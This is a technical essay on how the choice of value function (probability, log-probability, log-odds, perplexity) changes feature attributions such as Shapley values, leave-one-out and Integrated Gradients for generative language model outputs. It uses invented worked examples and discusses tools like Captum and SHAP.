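# Choosing the Value Function for Explaining Generative Model Outputs

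## What an attribution method needs from a generated output

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The analyst divides the input into features, such as words, sentences or image patches, and an attribution method gives each feature a number meant to measure its contribution to the output. Most of these methods are based on removing or altering a feature and measuring how much the output changes. This is straightforward for a classifier, because its output is already a number. If a model gives a photograph a 0.87 probability of showing a dog, and the probability drops to 0.31 when the analyst covers the dog's head, then the head accounts for a good part of the prediction.

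A language model that answers a question in a sentence doesn't produce a single number for an attribution method to explain, and neither does an image generator. One paragraph can't be subtracted from another, so the analyst has to choose a value function, which turns the model's behaviour into a single real number. The resulting attributions explain that number. Common choices for text include the probability of the answer, its logarithm, and the similarity between the answer and a new one that the model writes from an altered input. These can rank the same features differently, even for the same model and answer. Some differences between value functions are harmless, though, and simple algebra shows which.

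### Tokens, logits and the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an essay in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, puts the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 200,000 tokens. In the essay's example, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, including two each for "Krusty" and "Krab".

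At every step the network computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. In the essay's example, the most probable next token for the Krusty Krab question is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of 36%. A language model predicting the next token is a classifier with a very large number of classes, and the older attribution methods apply to it once the analyst picks a class to explain.

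Most answers have more than one token, however. The model appends each token it produces to the input and then predicts the next one, so the probability of a whole answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

By the chain rule of probability, if the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.25 and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the answer has probability 0.2. An analyst could also explain each output token separately. As the essay points out, this gives 48 attributions for eight input tokens and six output tokens. Explaining a single value for the whole answer gives eight.

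### Masks, rescoring and regeneration

Let D be the set of all d features. A mask keeps a subset S of D and deletes the other features or replaces them with a placeholder. The value function v(S) is a number that describes the model's behaviour under that mask, so v(D) is its value for the complete input and v(∅) is its value when every feature is deleted or replaced. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that in Shapley-based attribution the value function "is often the most consequential modelling choice". They mostly discuss how to fill in the absent features. For a classifier, they take the logit of the target class as the quantity to explain, but which quantity to use for generated text is an open question.

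Papers differ on what S stands for. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding interactions between features in long inputs, uses S for the features it masks. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", S = {3} means that a mask token replaces "never". *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, uses S for the features it keeps, as do all the formulas below. The difference is easy to overlook, and a Shapley value computed with the wrong reading of S has the right size but the wrong sign.

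An analyst can compute v(S) from a generative model in two ways. In rescoring, also known as teacher forcing, the analyst places the original output after the masked input and records the probability the model assigns to each output token. Kang and colleagues do this for text generation and describe it as well-established practice. In regeneration, the model generates a new output from the masked input, and the analyst measures how similar it is to the original.

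Rescoring measures how much less probable the original answer becomes, but does not show what the model would write instead. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the model may now prefer a refusal, a different fact, or the same fact in other words, and the drop is the same in all three cases. Rescoring also evaluates each later token as if the model had written the earlier ones, which it might never have done from the masked input. Regeneration shows the replacement, but the analyst has to choose and defend a similarity measure, and the result varies randomly if the model samples its output. Regeneration requires only the output text, whereas rescoring requires access to token probabilities. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, treats the two procedures as answers to different questions and argues that a test of an attribution for a whole output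 should rescore the original, because a newly generated sequence would test something else.

### An invented example

Suppose a model reads a context of three sentences, A, B and C, and answers a question with two tokens. Rescoring that answer under each of the eight possible masks gives the following invented probabilities.

| Sentences kept | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| none | 0.001 |
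| A | 0.001 |
| B | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 |
| A, B | 0.05 |
| A, C | 0.8 |
| B, C | 0.4 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 |

C is the most useful sentence on its own. A doesn't help alone or with B, but adding it to C raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, as a sentence explaining who "she" is in C might. B gives weak evidence for the answer whatever else is present. Any ranking of A and B has to weigh A's large effect with C against B's small effect in every context, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

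### Four ways to turn v into attributions

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. The analyst removes one feature from the complete input and records the drop:

$$a_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

With v as the probability in the table, A receives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, B receives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and C receives 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so the ranking is C, A, B. This takes only d + 1 evaluations of the model, but redundancy is a known weakness. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter a great deal together, because the features that remain make up for the one removed.

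Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. They average the effect of adding a feature over all sets of other features that might already be there:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) builds on an equivalent, more intuitive form of the Shapley value. Features join one at a time, and feature i's attribution is the change in v when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. The attributions add up to v(D) − v(∅), so if v is the probability, those of A, B and C sum to 0.899. An exact calculation needs v for every mask, which means eight values for three sentences and more than a million for twenty, so in practice analysts estimate the average from a sample.

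A linear surrogate is a simple model fitted to v. The analyst draws many masks, evaluates v on each, and looks for an intercept b₀ and one weight per feature that together predict v as well as possible:

$$\min_{b_0,\dots,b_d} \; \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - v(S)\Big)^2 + \Omega(b_1,\dots,b_d)$$

The weights b₁ to b_d are the attributions. π(S) sets how much each mask counts, and Ω is an optional penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Methods of this kind are usually called LIME or LASSO. For instance, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) draws masks uniformly at random and uses LASSO, on the reasoning that a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage. When that is true, the fit can succeed with fewer masks than sources.

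Covert and colleagues show that, without a penalty, changing π alone can turn the surrogate into either of the other two methods. If π counts only the complete input and the inputs with one feature missing, the surrogate's weights are the leave-one-out scores. A particular kernel that favours very small and very large sets gives the Shapley values. Weighting every mask equally gives the Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but count every set of other features equally.

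Integrated Gradients works differently, because it uses gradients in place of masks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline input x′, move in a straight line to the real input x, and add up the gradients of the explained quantity F along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

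For text, x consists of the vectors that represent the tokens inside the network, and the baseline x′ can be a vector of zeros. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They find that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough in practice. The method needs a quantity with a gradient, so it works with a log-probability but generally not with a comparison between two finished texts.

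### Which changes of v change the attributions

Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and the weights of a surrogate without a penalty all have the same algebraic form. Each attribution is a weighted sum of the values v(S), with coefficients that do not depend on v and that add up to zero:

$$a_i = \sum_S c_i(S)\,v(S), \qquad \sum_S c_i(S) = 0$$

Adding a constant k to v adds k times zero to every attribution, so the attributions don't change. Multiplying v by a positive constant multiplies every attribution by that constant. For example, switching from natural logarithms to bits makes every attribution about 1.44 times as large without changing their rankings or ratios. A negative factor also reverses the signs, so the sign is worth checking when a paper uses a loss or a perplexity, since both increase as the answer becomes less likely.

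Integrated Gradients follows the same rules because a constant has zero gradient and the method satisfies linearity, which Sundararajan and colleagues list among its axioms. With LASSO, the intercept absorbs an added constant as long as the penalty excludes b₀, but if v doubles, the penalty strength must double too, or the fit will set a different group of weights to zero.

The constant must also be the same for every mask. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which depends on the masked input. Switching from the logit to the log-probability therefore changes the value function by more than a constant.

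Many value functions are increasing transformations of one another. If p is a probability, then log p and the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) both rise whenever p rises. Suppose the analyst replaces v by g(v), where g is strictly increasing. For two features i and j under leave-one-out, the term for the complete input cancels:

$$a_i - a_j = v(D \setminus \{j\}) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Leave-one-out ranks first the feature whose removal leaves the lowest value. In the example, the remaining probability is 0.05 without C, 0.4 without A and 0.8 without B. Any increasing g preserves this order, so the ranking is C, A, B for the probability, the log-probability, the log-odds and every other increasing function of p.

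The choice of g can change the spacing between scores, and therefore which features pass a cut-off. In one experiment, *ContextCite* (2024) counts a source as relevant to a statement if removing it changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. By that standard, A (a factor of 2.25) and C (a factor of 18) are relevant and B (1.125) is not, but a threshold on the difference in probability could divide them differently. The choice of g can also change a ranking by absolute size when some features count against the answer. For example, if an answer has probability 0.5, removing one feature might raise it to 0.97 and removing another might lower it to 0.1. The first effect is larger in probability (0.47 against 0.40) but much smaller in logarithms (0.66 against 1.61).

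Replacing F with g(F) doesn't change how a plain gradient at a single point ranks the features, whether by signed value or by magnitude. By the chain rule, the gradient of g(F) is the gradient of F times g′(F), which is the same positive number for every feature at that point.

Shapley values enjoy no such protection. For three features, the formula above gives

$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(B)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AC) - v(BC)\big]$$

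Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the sum of two gaps, A's value minus B's with each sentence alone and with each beside C. In the example, B has the higher probability alone (0.05 against 0.001), and A has the higher probability beside C (0.8 against 0.4). An increasing g preserves the sign of each gap but can change its size, and so can change the sign of the sum. The gaps are −0.049 and 0.4 with probabilities, which ranks A higher, but −3.91 and 0.69 with logarithms, which ranks B higher. Such a reversal needs at least three features, because with two the order depends only on the value of each one alone.

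The coefficients of a surrogate that weights all eight masks equally differ by the same expression, so they reverse as well. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds a related effect in classifiers whose underlying score is a weighted sum of the features. A feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature's own value when the score is being explained, but also depends on the other features' values and how much they vary in the data when the probability computed from the score is explained instead.

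Integrated Gradients can rank features differently for F and g(F) because g′(F) varies along the path. In the made-up example F = 0.001 + 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the attributions for F are 0.3 and 0.6, so x₂ ranks first. For log F they are about 5.2 and 1.6, so x₁ ranks first. The logarithm magnifies changes that happen while F is small, and near the baseline almost all of the increase in F comes from x₁. The plain gradient at the input ranks x₂ first for both F and log F. Nguyen reports this kind of reordering in a real language model.

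### The other choices an analyst makes

Covert and colleagues describe 26 existing explanation methods by three choices: how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Any combination is possible. The value function v is the second choice, and Covert and colleagues note that only a few earlier works had considered it explicitly.

An attribution also depends on how the analyst removes part of the input. An analyst can delete a sentence, insert a placeholder, or substitute other content. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a tutorial that replaces one place name with another. The sentence stays plausible, but the attribution then measures the effect of this place compared with other places, rather than the effect of mentioning a place at all. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging over the values that the missing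 features would be likely to take given the ones that remain, which they show to be the only approach consistent with both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. Deletion is easier to carry out, but the model may then react to the gap in the text as well as to the missing information.

Different summary steps can give different attributions for the same v. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole value of 1 to x₁, the variable that sets the minimum, while Shapley values assign half to each variable. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

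For generative language models, Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a statement of five elements, which he calls an Attribution Contract.

| Element | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model quantity that the attribution explains, such as a logit, a probability or a log-likelihood | The probability of the answer, or a function of it |
| Conditioning | Whatever stays at its actual value and outside the set of things the analyst perturbs | The question and the two answer tokens |
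| Output | The target of the explanation, such as one token or a whole sequence | The two-token answer |
| Process | The way the model generates, such as left to right or by repeated refinement | Left to right |
| Eligible features | The parts that can receive credit | A, B and C |

The score corresponds to the choice of v, and two analysts can differ on it even if they agree on the other four elements. Those elements also affect the attribution. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the words the model has already written are eligible for credit, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next token. If the analyst holds those words fixed and leaves only the prompt eligible, the credit concentrates on "black".

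## Log-probability of the original output

Many attribution tools explain how probable the original output is, measured on a logarithmic scale. To compute this for one mask, the analyst rescores the output, takes the natural logarithm of each token's probability and adds up the results:

$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x_S is the masked input. The sum equals the log-probability of the whole output, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If only sentence C remains in the invented example, the two answer tokens might have probabilities of 0.21 and 0.95. Their logarithms, −1.56 and −0.05, add up to −1.61, which is the logarithm of 0.2.

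A difference between two values of v corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A drop of 0.69 means the original output is half as probable, and a drop of 2.3 means it is a tenth as probable, whatever the starting point.

The score depends on whether the output includes the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces when it has finished. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it, so its score measures how likely the model is to write this response and stop. Without that token, the score measures how likely the output is to begin this way, and "yes" gets the same score whether or not the model would have gone on to "yes, but only in winter".

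### One attribution for each output token

Attribution methods can take this sum apart again. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and the weights of a surrogate without a penalty are weighted sums of the values v(S), so if v_t(S) is the log-probability of output token t, then

$$a_i = \sum_S c_i(S) \sum_t v_t(S) = \sum_t \sum_S c_i(S)\, v_t(S) = \sum_t a_i^{(t)}$$

A feature's Shapley value for the whole output is therefore the sum of its Shapley values for the separate tokens. Integrated Gradients has the same property, because it is linear in the quantity it explains. LASSO doesn't, because its penalty may set a feature's weight to zero when it is fitted to each token's log-probability separately but not when it is fitted to the sum. The breakdown by token takes almost no extra compute, because one run of the model over the masked input and the original output gives the log-probabilities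 of all the output tokens.

Suppose the second answer token in the example, given the first, has probability 0.95 whenever C is present and 0.5 whenever it is absent. Only C affects this token, so C's Shapley value is log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64, and those of A and B are 0. For the first token, the Shapley values are 0.50 for A, 2.11 for B and 3.55 for C. Adding the values for the two tokens gives 0.50 for A, 2.11 for B and 4.19 for C for the whole answer.

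The total can hide effects that cancel. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values to explain the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" after the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Each detail in the prompt is compared with substitutes, such as other cities. "Palm Coast" scores +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking, and no other detail has a larger effect on golf or on hiking. Yet the city's three scores add up to about −0.07, the smallest total of the five details, while "lawyer" totals 0.59, so someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the city hardly mattered.

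An analyst who cares about one sentence of a longer response can sum over that sentence alone. *ContextCite* defines a statement as any unbroken run of tokens from position i to position j, and scores it given the input and the response so far. In logarithms this is

$$v_{i:j}(S) = \sum_{t=i}^{j} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the analyst divides a response into statements, a feature's attributions for the statements add up to its attribution for the whole response. When each statement is scored, the statements before it stay in place under every mask, even masks that remove their sources.

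### The defaults in Captum and SHAP

Captum, an open-source library from Meta, explains the sum of the token log-probabilities when the user supplies an output. Its current reference documentation, *LLM Attribution Classes*, still lists log-probability as the default for methods that perturb the input and probability as the alternative. If the user supplies no output, Captum has the model generate one, by default up to 25 tokens without random sampling. Captum then steps through the output token by token, as in generation, unless the user switches to a single run over the whole sequence, which is faster but may give slightly different logits. Leave-one-out and the methods that compute Shapley values directly return attributions for each output token and for the sequence. LIME and KernelSHAP, which fits a surrogate to approximate Shapley values, return attributions only for the sequence.

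SHAP, an open-source library built around Shapley values, uses log-odds instead. Its rescoring wrapper, the TeacherForcing class, applies the softmax to the logits and returns log(p / (1 − p)) for each output token. For a low-probability token this is almost the same as the log-probability, because 1 − p is close to 1. For a token with probability 0.99, the log-probability is −0.01 and the log-odds are 4.6. Adding SHAP's token scores over an answer gives neither the log-probability nor the log-odds of the whole answer. (ContextCite also uses log-odds, but of the whole response.) Two analysts who run the two libraries with default settings on the same model and answer are therefore explaining different quantities, and a heatmap doesn't show which one was used.

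Attributions can also differ between methods that use the same value function. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used the summed log-probability with both LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients in Captum to test whether the input words that matter for a model's answer also matter for the explanation it gives afterwards. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between the attributions for the answer and those for the explanation was about 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. The two runs used slightly different implementations of the model, which may account for some of the gap. However, training models to make answers and explanations agree under one attribution method improved agreement under that method but not under the other.

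### Why B outranks A

In the invented example, the log-probability of the answer is −6.91 with no sentences or with A alone, −3.00 with B or with A and B, and −1.61 with C. It is −0.92 with B and C, −0.22 with A and C, and −0.11 with all three. Averaging what each sentence adds over the six possible orders gives the Shapley values:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
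| A, B, C | 0 | 3.91 | 2.89 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.12 | 6.68 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3.91 | 2.89 |
| B, C, A | 0.81 | 3.91 | 2.08 |
| C, A, B | 1.39 | 0.12 | 5.30 |
| C, B, A | 0.81 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| Average | 0.50 | 2.11 | 4.19 |

The averages add up to 6.80, the difference between −0.11 and −6.91. As ratios, A multiplies the probability by about 1.65, B by 8.3 and C by 66, and together they raise it 900-fold, from 0.001 to 0.9.

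B scores higher than A because of the three orders in which it joins before C. Each time, it raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.05, and these three steps make up 93% of its score. That is a factor of 50, but at 0.05 the model would still write something else 19 times out of 20. A's largest contribution comes when it joins C and raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8. This changes what the model is likely to write much more, but it is only a factor of four. The logarithm gives the most weight to masks under which the model is very unlikely to produce the answer.

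The scores therefore depend on how improbable the answer is when the useful sentences are missing. Someone watching the model's answers would probably not notice if the answer's probability, both with no sentences and with A alone, were 0.0001 instead of 0.001. But the Shapley values of B and C would each rise by 1.15, to 3.26 and 5.34, while A's would stay at 0.50. For A to overtake B, the answer would need a probability above 0.025 with A alone. Leave-one-out avoids these masks because it never removes more than one sentence. Its scores in log-probability are 0.81 for A, 0.12 for B and 2.89 for C.

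Whether ranking B ahead of A is a mistake depends on the analyst's goal. B is evidence for the answer, and the model responds to it even when the context contains little else, so an analyst who treats attributions as measures of evidence has reason to rank it highly. An analyst who wants to shorten the context without losing the answer should keep A and C, but the Shapley values of the log-probability are highest for B and C.

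### What a fixed prefix does

Rescoring keeps the generated prefix (the output tokens before y_t) under every mask, and this prefix is often enough to predict y_t without the prompt. Once an answer begins "Leonardo da", the next word is almost certainly "Vinci", whether or not the prompt mentions him. Masking the prompt then has little effect on the later word, so the credit for the name is assigned where it first appears. C's 3.55 for the first answer token and 0.64 for the second show the same pattern.

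The score for a single late token or statement leaves out whatever the input contributed by shaping the earlier text, but the score for the whole output includes that contribution because the sum covers the token where the information first appeared.

The analyst can also include the generated prefix among the tokens that receive attribution. Nguyen measured the prefix's share using OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, and 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, applying Integrated Gradients to each token of answers up to 16 tokens long. The prefix received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and attributed the output only to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed. Its rank correlation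 with the earlier ranking was 0.63, and on average a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

The self-attribution fallacy, as Nguyen calls it, is reading the prefix's share as an answer to a question about the prompt. In his example, a practitioner finds an invented fact in a summary and runs an attribution on the offending word. Most of the credit goes to the summary words just before it and little to the source document, so the practitioner concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. But the attribution only shows which tokens helped predict the next one. To learn which part of the document led to the invented fact, the practitioner would have to fix the summary up to that point and attribute the fact to the document alone.

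The percentages are rough. They come from one model and describe each token's logit rather than its log-probability. Integrated Gradients also accounted poorly for the total change on this model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks and can switch between them along the integration path. Even with 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the change it should equal was 47%. The drop in correlation to 0.63 is good evidence that the choice of eligible features matters, but I don't expect the 29% to carry over to other models or longer answers.

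Attributions can also be misread when a tool never gives credit to the prefix. Captum's tutorial for language models explains a 15-token output with an array of 15 rows and 18 columns, one column for each input token and none for the output tokens. The fixed prefix still helps predict later tokens, but the array doesn't show its contribution. A row of small attributions near the end may only mean that the earlier output tokens had already made that token predictable.

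### Influence that passes through generated text

Fixing the prefix causes the most trouble when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses a dataset with questions such as how many letters are between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The director is Martha Coolidge, and the answer is four. Once the model has written "Martha" in its reasoning, it can count the letters without the passage that named her. If an analyst scores only the final answer, that passage may get almost no credit, even though the model could not have answered without it.

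Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, follows the influence back through the reasoning. It first applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated token or sentence, with both the prompt and all earlier generated text eligible for credit. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated part's scores sum to one. These shares form a matrix M, and the total influence is

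$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I - M)^{-1}$$

M contains the direct influence, M² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate part, and so on. The series ends because text can only influence what comes after it.

In an invented example, a prompt has two sentences, P₁ and P₂, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning before its answer. The reasoning draws 0.9 of its influence from P₁ and 0.1 from P₂. The answer draws 0.8 from the reasoning and 0.2 directly from P₂. Direct influence alone gives P₁ a score of 0 and P₂ a score of 0.2. CAGE also counts influence through the reasoning, so P₁ gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and P₂ gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

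Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with adding up direct influences, using five underlying attribution methods on Llama and Qwen models. In one test, they removed prompt sentences in order of attribution and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on a third dataset of arithmetic problems. A separate test on the arithmetic problems counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons, but the test is based on the assumption that all the relevant sentences should matter about equally, and a model may not use them equally.

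They criticize summing for ignoring influence between generated tokens. This criticism is right when the target is the final answer, but it has less force when the target is the whole response, because the sum then includes the log-probability of "Martha" itself and credits the passage for it. CAGE also loses some information to keep its shares stable. It sets negative effects, such as the −0.88 of "Palm Coast" on hiking, to zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that passing negative scores along the graph would make the results unstable and let information cancel. And because each part's shares sum to one, a sentence that barely depends on earlier text passes on as much influence as one that depends on it heavily.

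Other researchers keep the log-probability but change what it covers. A common first step is to hold the reasoning fixed. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, generates one reasoning trace per question with each model and measures the likelihood of that same trace under every later perturbation. Liang and colleagues score the reasoning and the answer together, so a passage gets credit for the reasoning it made possible. They also keep negative scores and sum token scores to get each sentence's score. In retrieval tasks with Qwen3-8B, their method recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the planted evidence than an earlier method, FlashTrace. However, a 500-token trace contributes a hundred times as many terms to the sum as a five-token answer, so the attributions mostly explain the trace.

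*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) treats every step of the reasoning as both an output and a feature. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one part of the prompt or reasoning at a time and records the log-probability of each later step, divided by that step's length. A single run of the model covers all the later steps, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of parts. The result is a table of how much each part affects each later step. Because the rest of the trace stays in place, the table shows direct effects, and the analyst has to follow them from step to step to find indirect ones.

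### Paraphrases and rare tokens

Log-probability is computed for an exact string, but a model can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose that with the full input a model gives the original wording a probability of 0.6 and a paraphrase 0.3. Without one sentence of the prompt, those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. The chance of a correct answer is 0.9 either way, but the sentence gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1, for its effect on the wording.

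Wei and colleagues choose this restriction deliberately, because they want to explain the specific steps that a user might see rather than the range of steps the model could have written, and because rescoring takes much less computation than generating new reasoning for every mask. This is a good reply when the question is about a particular text, such as where a quoted sentence came from, but a weak one when the analyst wants to know which source supplied a fact. For a short answer, the analyst can list the acceptable wordings and add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives zero in the example above. A paragraph has far too many acceptable wordings to list, so a similarity score on regenerated text may be better.

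Another objection is that a few rare tokens can dominate the sum. If the probability of a token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the sum drops by 4.6. More than 40 tokens would each have to lose a tenth of their probability to match that. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, a tutorial on stereotypes in language models, has a good example. It explains the output "They love their vodka!" after the input "I know many people who are Russian." and then repeats this with other nationalities. The scores are log-odds, but they are close to log-probabilities here because every output token has a probability below 10% with the full input.

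| Output token | Score of "Russian" | Score of "Spanish" |
|---|---|---|
| They | −0.488 | −1.015 |
| love | −0.089 | 0.353 |
| their | −0.024 | 0.010 |
| vodka | 2.648 | −0.028 |
| ! | 0.183 | 0.221 |
| Sum | 2.230 | −0.459 |

For "Russian", the dominant token is the one the analyst cares about, so the total gives the right impression. Rare tokens are often the names, numbers and facts that carry an answer's content, so their weight in the sum isn't a fault in itself. The total for "Spanish" misleadingly suggests that the word makes a remark about vodka less likely, when its effect on "vodka" is close to zero. The total is negative because "Spanish" makes the model less likely to begin the next sentence with "They". Scoring only the word "vodka", with the words before it fixed, removes the problem.

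## Log-perplexity and the effect of output length

A long output usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, even if the model predicts every token equally well, because each extra token adds another negative term to the sum. Log-perplexity allows for this by dividing by T, the number of output tokens. It also reverses the sign:

$$\text{log-perplexity}(S) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

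Its exponential is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. A model that hesitates between k equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of k, so lower values mean better predictions. For the invented example, with its two-token answer, the three quantities are:

| Sentences kept | Log-probability | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −6.91 | 3.45 | 31.62 |
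| A | −6.91 | 3.45 | 31.62 |
| B | −3.00 | 1.50 | 4.47 |
| C | −1.61 | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| A, B | −3.00 | 1.50 | 4.47 |
| A, C | −0.22 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| B, C | −0.92 | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| A, B, C | −0.11 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

An analyst who wants helpful features to get positive scores uses the negative log-perplexity, which is the average log-probability per token. Rescoring keeps the same output under every mask, so the output length T is constant and each attribution is the log-probability attribution divided by T. In the example, the Shapley values for A, B and C halve from 0.50, 2.11 and 4.19 to 0.25, 1.06 and 2.10. Their shares of the total are still 7%, 31% and 62%, and B still ranks above A.

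This wouldn't hold if the model wrote a new output for each mask and the analyst measured the log-perplexity of that output. T would vary between masks, and the log-perplexity would measure the model's confidence in whatever it had just written, so a confident refusal would score as well as a confident answer.

### Comparing outputs of different lengths

The division by T starts to matter when an analyst compares or averages attributions for several outputs. Suppose a prompt contains a document and an instruction about style, and the model produces a 2-token answer in one case and a 200-token answer in another. In both cases, removing the document makes one decisive token, a name, 100 times less likely and leaves the other tokens alone. Removing the instruction makes every token 5% less likely. The leave-one-out scores are:

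| Output | Feature | Log-probability | Negative log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | Document | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| 2 tokens | Instruction | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 200 tokens | Document | 4.61 | 0.023 |
| 200 tokens | Instruction | 10.26 | 0.051 |

Both value functions rank the features the same way within each output, but they differ in which scores stay constant across outputs. The document has the same effect on the name in both outputs, so its log-probability score is the same. Its log-perplexity score is a hundred times smaller for the long answer, because the effect is averaged over that answer's 199 other tokens too. The instruction has the same effect on each token in both outputs, so only its log-perplexity score stays the same.

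Switching from log-probability to negative log-perplexity can reverse the ranking of features by their average score over the two outputs. The instruction ranks first in log-probability, averaging 5.18 to the document's 4.61, but the document ranks first in negative log-perplexity, averaging 1.16 to the instruction's 0.05. Long outputs dominate an average of log-probability scores. In an average of log-perplexity scores, a feature that affects a few tokens counts most when the output is short.

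One solution is to convert each output's scores to shares of their total before averaging, which cancels T. The document then gets 98% for the short answer and 31% for the long one, or 64% on average. However, shares become unstable when positive and negative scores add up to nearly zero. They also give an output that hardly depends on the prompt as much weight as one that depends on it heavily.

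Fixed thresholds have the same problem. ContextCite counts a source as relevant if it changes the probability by a factor of two, which is a difference of 0.69 in log-probability at any length. In log-perplexity, the difference is 0.35 for a 2-token statement and 0.0035 for a 200-token one. If an analyst instead keeps every source that changes the log-perplexity by at least 0.1, a source has to change the probability of a 2-token answer by a factor of 1.22, but that of a 200-token answer by a factor of about 485 million. Small changes to each of the 200 tokens can multiply to a factor that large, but a source that supplied only the name would never pass.

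The issue also comes up inside a single response. Log-probability attributions for separate statements simply add up, but those for negative log-perplexity combine as a weighted average, in which a statement of T_k tokens has weight T_k/T:

$$a_i = \sum_k \frac{T_k}{T}\, a_i^{(k)}$$

Log-perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so a feature that matters a great deal to one short statement can have a small score for the whole response. AttriCoT, Wei and colleagues' method for reasoning traces, divides by the length of each step so that scores for short and long steps are comparable per token. However, this makes a step with one important number in a long sentence look less dependent on its source than a step with the number alone.

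### LASSO with a fixed penalty

Length can also change the attributions for a single output if the analyst fits a LASSO surrogate. LASSO adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the squared error. Dividing v by T, and writing the new weights as b_i/T, gives

$$\sum_S\Big(\frac{b_0}{T}+\sum_{i\in S}\frac{b_i}{T}-\frac{v(S)}{T}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\frac{|b_i|}{T}=\frac{1}{T^2}\Big[\sum_S\Big(b_0+\sum_{i\in S}b_i-v(S)\Big)^2+\lambda T\sum_i|b_i|\Big]$$

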